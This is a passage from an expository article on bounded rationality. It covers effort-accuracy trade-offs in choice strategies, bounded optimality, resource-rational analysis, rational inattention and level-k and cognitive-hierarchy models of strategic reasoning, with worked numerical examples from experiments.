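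Others reply that a reasoner's limits excuse an error without making it correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of arithmetic. The axioms set the same standard for children and adults, although a good teacher treats the two differently. A child who says that 17 × 24 is 400 may have done as well as anyone could expect, but the correct answer is still 408.

These two positions conflict less than they seem to, because we can judge an answer by the ideal standard and the person who gave it by a limited one. The flat-hunter's rule may then be sensible for her, even though it sometimes leads to circular choices. Tversky himself acknowledged in 1969 that a method that produces circular choices might be better once the time and effort of evaluating the options are taken into account. The remaining disagreement is largely about which of the two judgements the word "rational"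 should refer to.

It is harder to say what the limits are. The people who misjudged Linda were able to compare a group with a part of it, and most of them did so correctly when they counted cases. When Tversky and Kahneman showed a group of doctors their own errors, most were surprised and dismayed, so they accepted the standard they had broken. But 65 per cent of students found an argument about Linda based on resemblance more convincing than one based on the conjunction rule. One student, after conceding the rule, said, "I thought you only asked for my opinion." If a theorist can infer a person's limits from her mistakes, he can excuse any mistake. A standard that allows for limits therefore needs a separate measure of them, such as how much time or memory a calculation takes.

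## The cost of thinking and the choice of a strategy

Psychologists can measure the effort of thinking separately from people's mistakes by breaking a decision into small mental steps, such as reading a number, adding two numbers or comparing them. *A Componential Analysis of Cognitive Effort in Choice* (Bettman, Johnson and Payne, 1988) does this for six strategies for choosing among options, such as four candidates for a job.

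| Candidate | Leadership (weight 6) | Creativity (weight 4) | Experience (weight 2) | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 7 | 4 | 60 |
| B | 2 | 7 | 2 | 44 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 3 | 66 |
| D | 5 | 7 | 2 | 62 |

To work out the weighted totals and pick C, she needs 24 readings, 12 multiplications, 8 additions and 3 comparisons, or 47 steps. If she ignores the weights and adds up the raw scores, she needs only 23 steps, but A and C tie at 15. She can also use the lexicographic rule, which is related to take-the-best, and choose whoever scores highest on the most important attribute, leadership. She reads three weights and four leadership scores, makes five comparisons, and picks C after 12 steps.

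Bettman and colleagues trained seven adults to use the six strategies and gave them 20 choices with each. A computer hid every number until the person moved the mouse to it. Reading a number took about 1.2 seconds, an addition 0.8 and a multiplication 2.2. A model that gave each kind of step its own duration accounted for 84 per cent of the variation in response times, compared with 75 per cent for a model that only counted how many numbers people read. The durations varied between people but hardly depended on the strategy, so a researcher can estimate how long a new strategy would take from its steps. When people could choose their own strategy, the three slowest at arithmetic searched more selectively than the other four, as they would if they were avoiding arithmetic, but seven people are too few to be sure.

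### Effort, accuracy and deadlines

In *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making* (1986), Payne, Bettman and Johnson simulated ten strategies on random problems with two, five or eight options and two, five or eight attributes. They scored each strategy from 0, for doing no better than chance, to 1, for choosing as well as someone who works out all the weighted totals. They then repeated the simulation with a limit of 50 steps.

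| Strategy | Average steps without a limit | Similar weights | Very unequal weights | Similar weights, 50 steps | Very unequal weights, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted adding | 160 | 1.00 | 1.00 | .28 | .28 |
| Adding without weights | 85 | .89 | .67 | .72 | .55 |
| Lexicographic rule | 60 | .69 | .90 | .47 | .59 |
| Elimination by aspects | 87 | .67 | .66 | .49 | .65 |
| Satisficing | 49 | .32 | .31 | .30 | .23 |

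In elimination by aspects, which Amos Tversky proposed in 1972, the chooser drops every option that falls below a cutoff on the most important attribute, then does the same with the next most important attribute, and so on until one option remains. The satisficer in this simulation had a cutoff for every attribute and chose at random if no option met them all.

No simple strategy was best for every problem. Adding without weights worked well when the weights were similar, and the lexicographic rule worked well when one attribute mattered much more than the rest. The 50-step limit hurt weighted adding most, because its user may still be working through the first few options when time runs out, whereas someone who checks one attribute across all the options has at least compared them all. The figures also depend on the options, which in these problems could include some that were worse than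 another on every attribute. When Payne and colleagues removed such options, satisficing did little better than chance, while the lexicographic rule did as well as before.

They then watched 16 students at Duke University choose among gambles. Each set had four gambles with the same four probabilities but different prizes of up to $9.99, and the students used a mouse to uncover the numbers. The students had 15 seconds for some choices and unlimited time for others.

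Without a time limit, the students opened 35 boxes per choice and looked at them for 26 seconds in total. With the limit, they opened 17 and looked for 8 seconds. They spent less time on each box (0.49 seconds instead of 0.67) and a larger share of their time on the most likely outcome. They also shifted slightly toward comparing the gambles one outcome at a time, as users of the lexicographic rule do, but this shift was only marginally significant.

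In the first half of the experiment, participants scored .33 with the time limit and .63 without it, on a scale like the one in the simulation. In the second half they scored .63 with it and .61 without it, so they seem to have learned to choose well in 15 seconds.

The students also compared gambles outcome by outcome much more when one outcome was far more likely than the others. In the simulation, unequal probabilities changed each strategy's accuracy but not its effort, so people who cared only about saving effort would have had no reason to change strategies.

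Ten other students had a limit of 25 seconds. They mostly worked faster and showed no sign of changing strategy. Payne and colleagues suggest that people under pressure first speed up, then skip less important information, and change strategy only as a last resort. The evidence for this order is a comparison of two small groups. *When time is money* extended the work to situations where every delay has a cost. The lexicographic rule again did very well in simulations, and people generally adapted, but not always.

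### The value of a computation

The chooser also needs to know when thinking is worth its cost. She can compare the two with a quantity called the value of a computation:

value of a computation = expected value of her best option after the computation − value of her best option now − cost of the computation

Suppose a person is choosing between option A, which is worth 10, and option B, which is equally likely to be worth 4 or 14. She can find out B's value by thinking about it. Without thinking, she takes A, because B is worth only 9 on average. If she thinks first, she takes B when it is worth 14 and A otherwise, so she gets (14 + 10)/2 = 12 on average. Thinking therefore adds 2 to her average result before its cost, and it is worthwhile only if it costs less than 2.

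A computation is valuable only if it might change her choice. If B were worth 7 or 9, she would take A whatever she found out, so checking B would be worth nothing. If B were worth 4 or 14 but A were worth 13, checking would be worth only 0.5, because B could beat A by only 1.

Judging computations one at a time can be a mistake. Suppose a person is choosing between A, which is worth 10, and B, which has two hidden parts, each worth 0 or 6 with equal chance. Checking only one part gains her nothing, because even if it is worth 6, B is worth 9 on average and she still takes A. But one time in four both parts are worth 6, and B is worth 12. If she plans to check the second part whenever the first is worth 6, she gains 2 one time in four, or 0.5 on average. The plan takes one and a half checks on average, so it is worthwhile if each check costs less than a third. To discover this she has to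 consider whole sequences of computations, and with many parts there are a great many sequences.

### Bounded optimality

I. J. Good proposed that a rational person should maximise expected utility while accounting for the cost of deliberation, which he called type II rationality. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), the computer scientists Russell and Subramanian objected that choosing the best computations for each decision is often harder than making the decision itself. They suggested instead optimising the program that makes the decisions.

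An agent in their theory consists of a machine and a program that runs on it. For a given machine and a given set of situations, the bounded-optimal program is

the program, among all those the machine can run, with the highest expected performance in those situations

Thinking time affects an agent's performance because a decision can come too late. A chess program that always finds the perfect move but loses on time performs badly. No real computer can play perfectly, but each has a best possible program by definition, even if nobody knows what it is.

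Russell and Subramanian worked out the best programs for simple cases, including a machine that sorts mail. If every second has a fixed cost, the best program uses the one method whose quality minus time cost is highest. Suppose a machine can read addresses in three ways:

| Method | Letters sorted correctly (per cent) | Seconds | Score at 2 points a second | Score at 10 points a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
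| Quick | 80 | 1 | 78 | 70 |
| Careful | 92 | 3 | 86 | 62 |
| Exhaustive | 97 | 8 | 81 | 17 |

The careful method is best when the penalty is 2 points per second, and the quick one is best when it is 10. The designer makes this comparison once, and the machine then sorts millions of letters without repeating it.

### Resource rationality

In *Resource-rational analysis* (2020), Lieder and Griffiths applied the same idea to people. Resource rationality means making the best use of limited cognitive resources, taking the cost of thinking into account. They wanted to narrow down theories of the mind, since infinitely many mental processes could produce any given behaviour. They thought researchers in the tradition of Tversky and Kahneman often used "bounded rationality" without stating the limits precisely, which leaves too many of these processes possible.

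Their method begins with the problem that a mental process has to solve. The researcher then proposes what operations the mind can perform and what they cost, and works out which way of using them gives the best trade-off between accuracy and cost. Finally, she tests the prediction on people and revises her assumptions if it fails.

Researchers can treat an agent's limits as fixed, like the memory of Russell and Subramanian's machine, or subtract from the agent's utility each time it uses a resource to think. Benthall and Lujan (2026) describe the second approach in *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* and model agents who choose what to remember as well as what to do.

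With this method, a researcher who is free to choose which operations the model assumes and what they cost may be able to make almost any behaviour look optimal. The best tests are therefore those in which the experimenter sets the costs that participants face.

Lieder, Griffiths and two colleagues ran such a test on anchoring. In their 2018 model, a person starts with the anchor and improves her estimate through small random adjustments, each of which takes time. On average, the error shrinks quickly at first and then more and more slowly. Suppose the anchor is 40 away from her best estimate, each adjustment halves the distance, and she loses one point for each unit of error. The first adjustment then saves her 20 points, the second 10 and the third 5.

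| Adjustments | Remaining error | Total cost if an adjustment costs 4 | Total cost if an adjustment costs 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 1 | 20 | 24 | 28 |
| 2 | 10 | 18 | 26 |
| 3 | 5 | 17 | 29 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 18.5 | 34.5 |

She should stop after three adjustments in the first case and two in the second, so her estimate stays closer to the anchor when time is more valuable. Someone who starts too low or too high will stop with an error in the same direction, as people did after watching the wheel of fortune.

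In two experiments, Lieder and his colleagues varied the costs of time and error separately. People adjusted less when time cost more and adjusted more when errors cost more, whether they had produced the starting number themselves or the experimenters had supplied it. The model also reproduced ten earlier findings on anchoring, including that paying for accuracy helps more when people come up with their own starting number. The results suggest that people who adjust too little are often saving time sensibly, but they do not explain why someone would start from a number produced by a wheel of fortune.

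### Planning a route

In 2022 Frederick Callaway, Griffiths, Lieder and colleagues published a similar test of how people plan several steps ahead. People chose routes through a small map on which each stop had a hidden gain or loss. They had to click on a stop to see its value, and each click had a cost. The clicks let the researchers follow people's planning as it happened. The researchers calculated which stops an optimal planner would check, and when she would quit checking and set off.

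Best-first search, a well-known heuristic, keeps exploring whichever route looks best so far. It came close to optimal on some maps but not on others. If all the large gains and losses are at the ends of the routes, for example, a planner does better to look there first than to work outwards from the start.

People changed how they planned to suit the map. The optimal model broadly matched their behaviour, and no single heuristic did. But people also departed from the optimal model in systematic ways. Callaway and colleagues thought these departures might come from mental limits that the model left out. They may be right, but their explanation needs a further experiment before it counts as evidence for the theory.

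### Learning which strategy to use

People who already have several strategies can learn from experience which one to use. Jörg Rieskamp and Philipp Otto proposed a theory of this in 2006. Each strategy has an expectancy, a number that reflects how well it has done, and the chance of using a strategy is its share of the total:

probability of using strategy i = expectancy of i / sum of all expectancies

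After each choice, the person adds her payoff to the expectancy of the strategy she used.

Suppose a banker has to judge which of two companies is more creditworthy. She begins with an expectancy of 15 for weighing all the cues and 5 for take-the-best, so she uses take-the-best a quarter of the time. Each correct judgement adds 1 to the expectancy of the strategy she used, and each mistake subtracts 1. If she uses take-the-best and is right, its expectancy rises to 6, and she will use it next time with probability 6/21, or 29 per cent. If take-the-best is right 90 per cent of the time and weighing the cues 60 per cent, after 100 rounds she will be using take-the-best for about 60 per cent of her judgements.

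Rieskamp and Otto tested the theory in four experiments with tasks like the banker's. People's judgements improved greatly with feedback. Once they had practised enough, the strategy with the highest payoff in their task also best predicted their judgements. The theory predicted those judgements better than several rivals, including one in which people compare each new case with cases they remember.

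The theory could also explain why most players in the stock-market game kept their old strategy after the payoffs changed. By round 100 the banker's two expectancies add up to nearly 70, so one more gain or loss barely changes her preference. But a person who learns in this way needs repeated choices and prompt feedback, so the theory explains little about how people pick a strategy for a problem they face only once, such as buying a house.

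### Paying for information

Economists have developed a theory of limited attention that leaves out mental steps. Christopher Sims assumed that people can look as closely as they like at anything, but that information is costly. He measured information by how much it reduces uncertainty, so that learning how a fair coin landed provides about 0.69 units. His theory is called rational inattention because a person who maximises utility will choose to remain partly ignorant.

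Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay worked out in 2015 what this means for a choice among several options. If all the options look alike beforehand, and information costs λ per unit, then

probability of choosing option i = exp(value of i / λ) / sum of exp(value of j / λ) over all options j

Economists had long used this formula, called the logit, to describe choices with random errors, including errors in games. Matějka and McKay showed that the errors can result from an optimal decision about how closely to examine the options.

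Suppose a shopper must choose between two options, one worth 10 and the other 8, and can't tell which is better without looking into them. If she guesses, she gets 9 on average.

| Cost of information | Chance of choosing the better option (per cent) | Average value of her choice | Average spent on information | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 73 | 9.46 | 0.22 | 9.24 |
| 10 | 55 | 9.10 | 0.05 | 9.05 |

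When information costs 2 per unit, being certain which option is better would cost her 1.39, more than the 1 she could gain over guessing. She therefore gathers a little information and accepts some mistakes. At a cost of 10 per unit, she gathers almost none.

When the options look different beforehand, the formula multiplies each exponential by the share of all such choices in which she would pick that option. Suppose the option worth 10 is of a kind she picks only one time in five. At a cost of 2, she will choose it only 40 per cent of the time, although it is better. Her expectations affect her choice because relying on them saves her some of the effort of examining the options.

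The theory of rational inattention also avoids a well-known fault in the ordinary logit formula. If a commuter finds a bus and a train equally good, the formula gives each a probability of one half. With a second bus that differs only in colour, the formula gives each of the three one third, so she becomes more likely to take a bus. Under rational inattention, she treats the two buses as one option, so the train's probability stays at one half.

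Mark Dean and Nathaniel Neligh tested the theory in laboratory experiments published in 2023. People paid more attention when more money was at stake, as the general theory predicts, but their attention did not change with the stakes in the way Sims's measure of cost implies. Some possibilities were also harder to tell apart than others, whereas Sims's measure assigns the same cost to every unit of information. Similarly, the students who searched lists of sums accepted smaller totals when the sums were longer. A theory that counts mental steps can predict this difference in advance, while rational inattention needs a new λ for each type of sum.

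### The cost of following a rule

Some game theorists measure the complexity of a rule by the smallest finite automaton that could follow it. A finite automaton is an imaginary machine with a fixed number of internal states. Each state specifies an action, and the machine's input determines which state comes next. A rule such as "cooperate until the other player fails to, and never cooperate again" needs two states, one for cooperating and one for refusing.

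In 2020 the economist Ryan Oprea tested whether people find rules with more states more burdensome. He paid them to respond to sequences of letters according to various rules, then measured how much money they would give up to avoid following each rule again. They gave up substantial amounts, and more for rules with more states. Practice with a rule and the way Oprea presented it also affected how burdensome people found it. The number of states is therefore a reasonable first measure of a rule's burden, but an incomplete one.

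Limits on the number of states can change what players do in a game. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each decide whether to cooperate. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets 0 and the other gets 5. They play exactly 100 rounds. In the last round, each does better by refusing, whatever the other does. Since both know this, cooperating in round 99 cannot bring about cooperation in round 100, so they refuse in round 99 too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. Perfectly rational players therefore never cooperate, and earn 100 each.

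Abraham Neyman showed in 1985 that players limited to finite automata can do much better. Suppose both use the two-state rule above. They cooperate throughout and earn 300 each. A player could earn 302 by cooperating for 99 rounds and refusing in the last, but he would need 100 states to keep track of the round. With fewer states, and seeing the same thing every round, he starts repeating himself after at most 99 rounds, so he must refuse by round 99 or not at all. Refusing in round 99 earns him 98 × 3 + 5 + 1 = 300, the same as cooperating, and refusing earlier earns him less. Neither player can gain by changing his rule, so cooperation is a Nash equilibrium. More generally, as Russell and Subramanian summarise the theorem, an essentially cooperative equilibrium exists as long as the number of states is less than exponential in the number of rounds.

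People can easily count to 100, so the theorem does not by itself explain human cooperation. In an experiment published in 1986, Reinhard Selten and Rolf Stoecker had people play a series of ten-round games. Experienced players usually cooperated until near the end and then stopped, which shows that they were keeping track of the rounds. Their cooperation must have had some other cause, such as uncertainty about when the other player would stop.

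### Deciding how to decide

Weighing the cost of thinking also takes thought, which has its own cost. A person may then need to decide whether that weighing is worth the time, and so on without end.

In practice she can stop the regress in several ways. A rough estimate of what a check is worth is often enough. If option B can never beat A by more than 1, checking B is worth at most 1, and she can skip the check if it costs more. She can also rely on habit. Under Rieskamp and Otto's theory, she repeats whatever has worked and never calculates the value of a computation. In Russell and Subramanian's approach, the program is chosen before the decisions are made, and one program serves for many of them. In 1991 the economist Barton Lipman showed mathematically that, under certain conditions, an endless series of decisions about how to decide reduces to a single ordinary choice.

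Leonard Savage's example of a remote digit of π raises a deeper problem. Suppose a person can win $10 by naming the digit, and computing it would cost $20. If she guesses, she has one chance in ten and can expect to win $1. Computing the digit could add at most $9, less than it costs, so she should guess. This advice is sound, but the reasoning behind it conflicts with expected-utility theory. Under the theory, she must already give the correct digit a probability of 1 because it follows from what she knows, so computing it would be worth nothing to her.

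According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Savage wondered whether anyone could improve the theory by allowing for the cost of thinking. He was "inclined to believe but unable to demonstrate" that this would lead to a paradox. Good suggested that someone betting on a digit she has not computed could imagine an accomplice who knows it but keeps it to himself. She can then be uncertain about what the accomplice knows without contradicting herself, and bet accordingly. A second proposal is to count as possible anything she has not yet found to be inconsistent with what she knows, so all ten digits remain possible until she does the computation. Her probabilities may then be inconsistent in ways she has not noticed, and a bookmaker who has already computed the digit could profit from them.

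### When the best heuristic is too hard to find

Simon recommended heuristics because optimisation is often beyond anyone's computing power. Iris van Rooij and her colleagues have argued that this leaves the difficulty of finding heuristics that suit the environment. They proved that the general problem of assembling a well-adapted set of heuristics is itself intractable. This means that, on an assumption nearly all computer scientists accept, the time needed to solve the hardest cases grows explosively with the size of the problem, as it does for the travelling salesman problem.

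Evolution and learning have had a long time to find good heuristics, but van Rooij and her colleagues argue that their generations and trials are limited, and that an intractable problem is as hard for them as for a computer. A better objection to the proof is that it covers all possible environments, including the most awkward. Real environments may be easier, for instance because cues tend to favour the same option, and then many different heuristics do about equally well. But a theorist who relies on this has to identify the features that make real environments easy.

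Defenders can also say that people don't need the best heuristic. Lieder and Griffiths, for example, do not expect people's heuristics to be perfectly resource-rational. They use the optimal heuristic as a source of hypotheses, so the researcher does the hard calculation and can choose small problems.

But settling for less than the best does not always make a problem easier. Liu (2026), in *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing*, examined a person who knows how a piece of evidence, or signal, was produced but has to work out what it implies, as a drug regulator must with the results of a trial. If no action is best in every state, no fast method always finds the best choice. Fast approximate methods also fail if they must work after every possible signal. Suppose the stallholder's ice cream paid 20 in the rain instead of losing 40. If she always orders ice cream, she gets at least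 two-thirds of the highest expected payoff, whatever the forecast, because sandwiches pay only 30 in the rain. Liu's theorem implies that no fast method can guarantee her more than that after every signal, even if only two are possible.

The difficulty largely disappears if she accepts an occasional bad choice and there are not too many possible forecasts. She can then run many simulations of the process that produces the forecast, note how often each kind of weather leads to the forecast she has received, and choose accordingly. Her choices will be close to the best for most of the forecasts she gets, and her mistakes will mostly follow rare forecasts.

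## Level-k and cognitive hierarchy: predicting others with a few steps of reasoning

Players trying to outguess one another could reason about each other without end. Level-k reasoning and the cognitive hierarchy are two models in which players stop after a few steps.

Researchers developed both models largely by studying a laboratory guessing game in which each player chooses a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins a prize. The game resembles a newspaper competition that the economist John Maynard Keynes compared to the stock market in 1936. Readers picked the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs, and the prize went to the reader whose picks came closest to the average picks. To win, a reader had to guess what the others would pick, knowing that they were guessing too.

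### Why the equilibrium is 0 and what people guess

The average cannot be above 100, so two thirds of it cannot be above 66.7, and a higher guess makes no sense. If all the players see this, nobody guesses above 66.7, and the winning number cannot be above 44.4. If they all see that too, it cannot be above 29.6. Each step cuts the limit by a third, and after twelve steps it is below 1. Only 0 survives every step, and everyone guessing 0 is the game's only Nash equilibrium. The winning number is then 0, and nobody gains by changing. If everyone guessed 30, the winning number would be 20, and a player could do better by guessing less.

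Someone who follows this argument to the end should guess 0 only if she expects the others to follow it too. In *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, Nagel (1995) had groups of 15 to 18 students in Bonn play for a prize of 20 marks. In the first round nobody guessed 0. The average guess was about 37, and many guesses were close to 33 or 22. When the winning number was half the average instead of two thirds, the guesses clustered near 25 and 12.5. When groups play repeatedly, their guesses move towards 0.

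Five minutes in a laboratory may be too little time to think, so in 1997 researchers ran the game in three newspapers and magazines. Readers had a week or two to answer and could win prizes worth hundreds of dollars. Nagel, Bosch-Domènech and colleagues (1999) compared the results in *One, Two, (Three), Infinity*.

| Publication | Entries | Average guess | Winning number |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Financial Times* (Britain) | 1,476 | 18.9 | 13 |
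| *Expansión* (Spain) | 3,696 | 25.5 | 17.0 |
| *Spektrum der Wissenschaft* (Germany) | 2,728 | 22.1 | 14.7 |

The readers' most popular numbers were again about 33 and 22, along with the equilibrium. About 13 per cent of readers chose the equilibrium, compared with between 20 and 40 per cent of economists and students of game theory. Some readers did their own research. One ran the game on the internet with 150 people, found a winning number of 14.8, entered 14.2 in the *Spektrum* contest and narrowly lost to someone who had entered 14.7.

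Many *Spektrum* readers also explained their choices. Nagel and colleagues looked at 50 who had described the whole argument for 0 and found that 21 of them entered 0 or 1. The other 29 chose higher numbers because they doubted that everyone would reason that far, but most of them stayed below 10 and so still overestimated how far the other readers would reason.

### Level-k reasoning

Level-k reasoning accounts for the popularity of 33 and 22. A level-0 player does not think about the others. In the guessing game she picks any number with equal probability, so level-0 players average 50. A level-1 player believes that everyone else is at level 0 and gives the best response, two thirds of 50. A level-2 player believes that everyone else is at level 1, and so on. If a player ignores the small effect of her own guess on the average, her guess at level k is

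50 × (2/3)^k

which gives 33.3, 22.2 and 14.8 for levels 1, 2 and 3.

Every player above level 0 makes the best choice given her beliefs, and goes wrong only because her picture of the other players is too simple. Most people can carry out this reasoning. Reinhard Selten thought people naturally look at games step by step in this way. He considered equilibrium circular, because each player's choice must fit her beliefs, which must in turn fit everyone's choices.

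Oddly, though, the model implies that beyond the first few levels, players who reason more predict others less accurately. A level-5 player guesses 6.6 because she is certain that everyone else will guess 9.9, although the average guess in experiments is typically between 20 and 35.

### The cognitive hierarchy

Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, removed this oddity by letting players expect a mixture of people. A player who takes k steps of reasoning believes that all the others take fewer than k, but she knows the relative numbers of those who take none, one, two and so on. The share of players who take k steps follows a standard statistical formula, the Poisson distribution:

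share taking k steps = e^(−τ) × τ^k / k!

τ (tau) is the average number of steps of reasoning. The share of players taking k steps is τ/k times the share taking k − 1, so this ratio falls as k rises, as one would expect if each step strains memory more than the one before.

Suppose τ is 1.5. Then 22 per cent of players take no steps and 33 per cent take one. A player who takes two steps leaves everyone else out of account, which turns these shares into 40 and 60 per cent. She expects an average of

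0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40

and guesses two thirds of that, about 27.

| Steps | Share of players (per cent) | Guess in the level-k model | Guess in the cognitive hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 | random, 50 on average | random, 50 on average |
| 1 | 33 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 25 | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 13 | 14.8 | 23.9 |
| 4 | 5 | 9.9 | 22.8 |
| 5 | 1 | 6.6 | 22.5 |

With these players, the average guess in the cognitive hierarchy is 33.5 and the winning number is 22.3. A player who takes four steps guesses close to that number and would gain almost nothing by thinking further. Players at every level are still overconfident, since each believes that nobody else thinks as hard as she does. Camerer and colleagues defend this assumption with evidence that people persistently overrate their own skill relative to others.

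They estimated τ for 24 sets of guessing-game data. The estimates averaged 1.6, with a median of 1.3, but ranged from 0 to 4.9. The estimate was 1.0 for a group of chief executives, 1.1 for a group of 80-year-olds, 2.8 for portfolio managers and 3.7 for game theorists. Across 60 estimates from other kinds of games, the median was 1.55.

The cognitive hierarchy also explains how people can come close to an equilibrium at the first attempt. Suppose many players decide at the same moment whether to enter a market that has room for 30 per cent of them. Entrants earn 1 if there is room for all of them and nothing if there is not, and those who stay out earn 0.5. In equilibrium about 30 per cent enter. With τ at 1.5, half of the level-0 players enter. Level-1 players expect half of everyone to enter, so they stay out. Level-2 players think that 40 per cent of the others are at level 0 and that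 half of those will enter. They therefore expect only 20 per cent to enter, which leaves room for more, so they enter. Players at higher levels expect too many entrants and stay out. In all, 36 per cent enter. Daniel Kahneman, surprised by how well people in such experiments divided themselves up without communicating, wrote in 1988 that to a psychologist it "looks like magic". The model also departs from equilibrium in the same direction as real players, who enter a little too often when the market is small and not often enough when it is large.

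Both models do worse at explaining the guessing game when only two people play it. With two players, the lower guess always wins. If they guess 60 and 30, for example, the average is 45 and the winning number is 30. Since 0 can never lose, a player doesn't need to predict the other's guess, and anyone who takes even one step of reasoning should choose 0. But 24 students at Pasadena City College guessed 54 on average. At the California Institute of Technology the average was 22, and 0 was the most common guess but far from universal. Mistaken beliefs about the other player cannot explain these errors. Many of the students must have misunderstood the game, and some of the high guesses in larger groups may have the same cause.

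### Asking for 11 to 20 shekels

Even a guess that matches a level's prediction is ambiguous. A player who guesses 22 may be at level 2, or she may have ruled out all numbers above 66.7, treated the rest as equally likely, and taken two thirds of their average, 33.3, which also gives 22.2. *The 11–20 Money Request Game* (Arad and Rubinstein, 2012) introduces a game with less room for such alternative explanations. Two players each request a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receive what they request. A player who requests exactly one shekel less than the other gets another 20.

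Someone who does not think about her opponent would naturally ask for 20, the largest sum. The best response to 20 is 19, the best response to 19 is 18, and so on, so each level's choice is easy to work out. A player's best choice can also stay the same when she has some doubt about her opponent, whereas in the guessing game any change in what she expects changes her guess. Here, a player who thinks that her opponent will request 19 or 20 should request 18 as long as she thinks the probability of 19 is above 52.5 per cent.

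Arad and Rubinstein gave the game to 108 economics students in Tel Aviv who had not studied game theory.

| Request | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium (per cent) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 25 | 20 | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| Students (per cent) | 4 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 6 | 32 | 30 | 12 | 6 |

In equilibrium, players choose at random in these proportions, which make every request from 15 to 20 worth 20 shekels on average. A request of 17, for example, brings 17 for certain and a 15 per cent chance of the 20-shekel bonus, which is worth another 3 on average. Half of the students would have requested 15 or 16 in equilibrium, but only 7 per cent did, while 74 per cent requested 17, 18 or 19, the choices at levels 3, 2 and 1. Against these opponents the best request was 17, worth 23 shekels on average.

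After the game, Arad and Rubinstein unexpectedly asked the students to explain their choices. Almost all who had requested 17, 18 or 19 described level-k reasoning, though only 77 per cent of those who had requested 17 did. Students who had requested lower amounts often said they had guessed. Only one student described a fourth step, and none described a fifth.

The students did not reason more deeply in two variants of the game. One made 20 a more attractive starting point by giving the bonus to a player who requested 20 when the other requested 11. The other removed the cost of lowering the request further. Three steps therefore seem close to the limit of what people do in a new game, even when each step is easy. Manning and Horton (2026), in *General Social Agents*, have since used the students' choices to build AI agents that reason to different depths, to predict how people will play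 games that nobody has played.

### Which facts people look up

We can't learn much about an individual from a single choice, since anyone can pick 18 by luck. In *Cognition and Behavior in Two-Person Guessing Games*, Costa-Gomes and Crawford (2006) had each person play 16 different games against changing partners, without learning any results. Each player had a lower limit, an upper limit and a target, and earned more the closer her guess came to her target times her partner's guess. These six numbers, three for each player, changed from game to game, and the computer hid them until a player looked them up.

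Suppose a player's limits are 100 and 500 and her target is 0.7, while her partner's limits are 300 and 900 and his target is 1.3.

| Player | What she expects her partner to guess | Her guess |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 600, the middle of his range | 420 |
| Level 2 | 390, or 1.3 times the middle of her own range | 273 |
| Level 3 | 546, or 1.3 times a level-1 guess of 420 | 382 |
| Equilibrium | 300, his lower limit | 210 |

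These guesses are so far apart that a series of them can identify a player's type. Of 88 people, 43 made exactly the guess that one type would make in at least 7 of the 16 games. Twenty of them were at level 1, twelve at level 2 and three at level 3, and eight played the equilibrium. Each guess could take at least 200 values, so luck cannot account for so many exact matches. Confusion, generosity or fear of risk would not have produced them either. The 35 people at levels 1 to 3 understood the games and pursued their own payoffs, but they had too simple a view of their partners. The other 45 were harder to classify, although most of them usually avoided guesses that could never be best.

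The look-ups provide a check on this classification. A level-1 player needs her partner's limits and her own target, but not his target. A level-2 player needs his target and her own limits to work out what a level-1 partner will guess. When Costa-Gomes and Crawford combined the look-ups with the guesses and discarded types that might have fitted by accident, they could classify 55 of the 88 people with confidence. Twenty-nine were at level 1, fourteen at level 2 and one at level 3, while ten played the equilibrium and one responded best to what people actually did. These figures are close to those from guesses alone. The combined analysis found almost no players who ruled out impossible guesses before averaging, a type that is hard to tell from level 2 in the original guessing game.

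### What level 0 does

All the higher levels depend on what level 0 does, which researchers usually have to assume. They typically assume that level-0 players choose at random, though few think that many such players exist. Gill and Rosokha (2026) explain in *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games* that level 0 mainly represents what level-1 players believe about others, and that estimates of its share are usually small or zero. Researchers therefore can't observe level-0 players to find out how they behave.

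The assumption about level-0 players hardly matters in the 11–20 game, because 19 is the best response both to a player who asks for 20 and to one who asks for a random amount. It matters a great deal in a hiding game in which one player puts a treasure in one of four boxes, marked A, B, A and A, and the other opens one box. The B and the boxes at the ends stand out, and the analyst has to decide how strongly level-0 players are drawn to them. In 2007, Vincent Crawford and Nagore Iriberri made assumptions about this that led them to classify many players at levels 3 and 4. Stefan Penczynski later studied the arguments that people gave when they played the game. The players had no common starting point, and only a few reasoned more than two steps beyond their own.

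Small details of presentation may also change the starting point. The *Financial Times* explained the guessing game with an example in which 20 won, and guesses above 50 were much rarer in its contest than in the Spanish and German ones. A researcher who adjusts level 0 for each new game can fit many past results but has little basis for predicting behavior in the next game.

### Whether a person keeps the same level

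The models would be most useful if each person kept the same level from one game to another, so that someone at level 2 in the guessing game would also be at level 2 in a price war. Sotiris Georganas, Paul Healy and Roberto Weber tested this in *On the Persistence of Strategic Sophistication* (2015). They had the same people play a family of guessing games like those of Costa-Gomes and Crawford and a family of games in which players gain by undercutting each other.

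People's levels in one family of games had no correlation with their levels in the other. Knowing that Ann reasoned further than Bob in one family did not help predict which of them would reason further in the other. Levels were fairly steady within one family but not the other, and tests of strategic reasoning mostly did not predict them. Kyle Hyndman and two colleagues found in 2022 that people also differ in how steady their levels are. Some held beliefs of the same level in every game, usually level 1, while others changed level from game to game and tended to reason further.

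These results weaken predictions about individuals much more than predictions about groups. The average number of steps may be similar in two games even if different people reason more deeply in each. But a theory that cannot predict where each person will stop needs some explanation of why people stop.

### Depth that depends on stakes and opponents

Larbi Alaoui and Antonio Penta offered one in 2016, in *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning*. In their model a person acts as if she compared the value of each further step of reasoning with its cost. The cost depends on her abilities and on the game, and the value depends on the payoffs. She stops as soon as the next step costs more than it is worth. How far she can see is only half of the matter, however, because her best choice also depends on how far she thinks her opponent sees:

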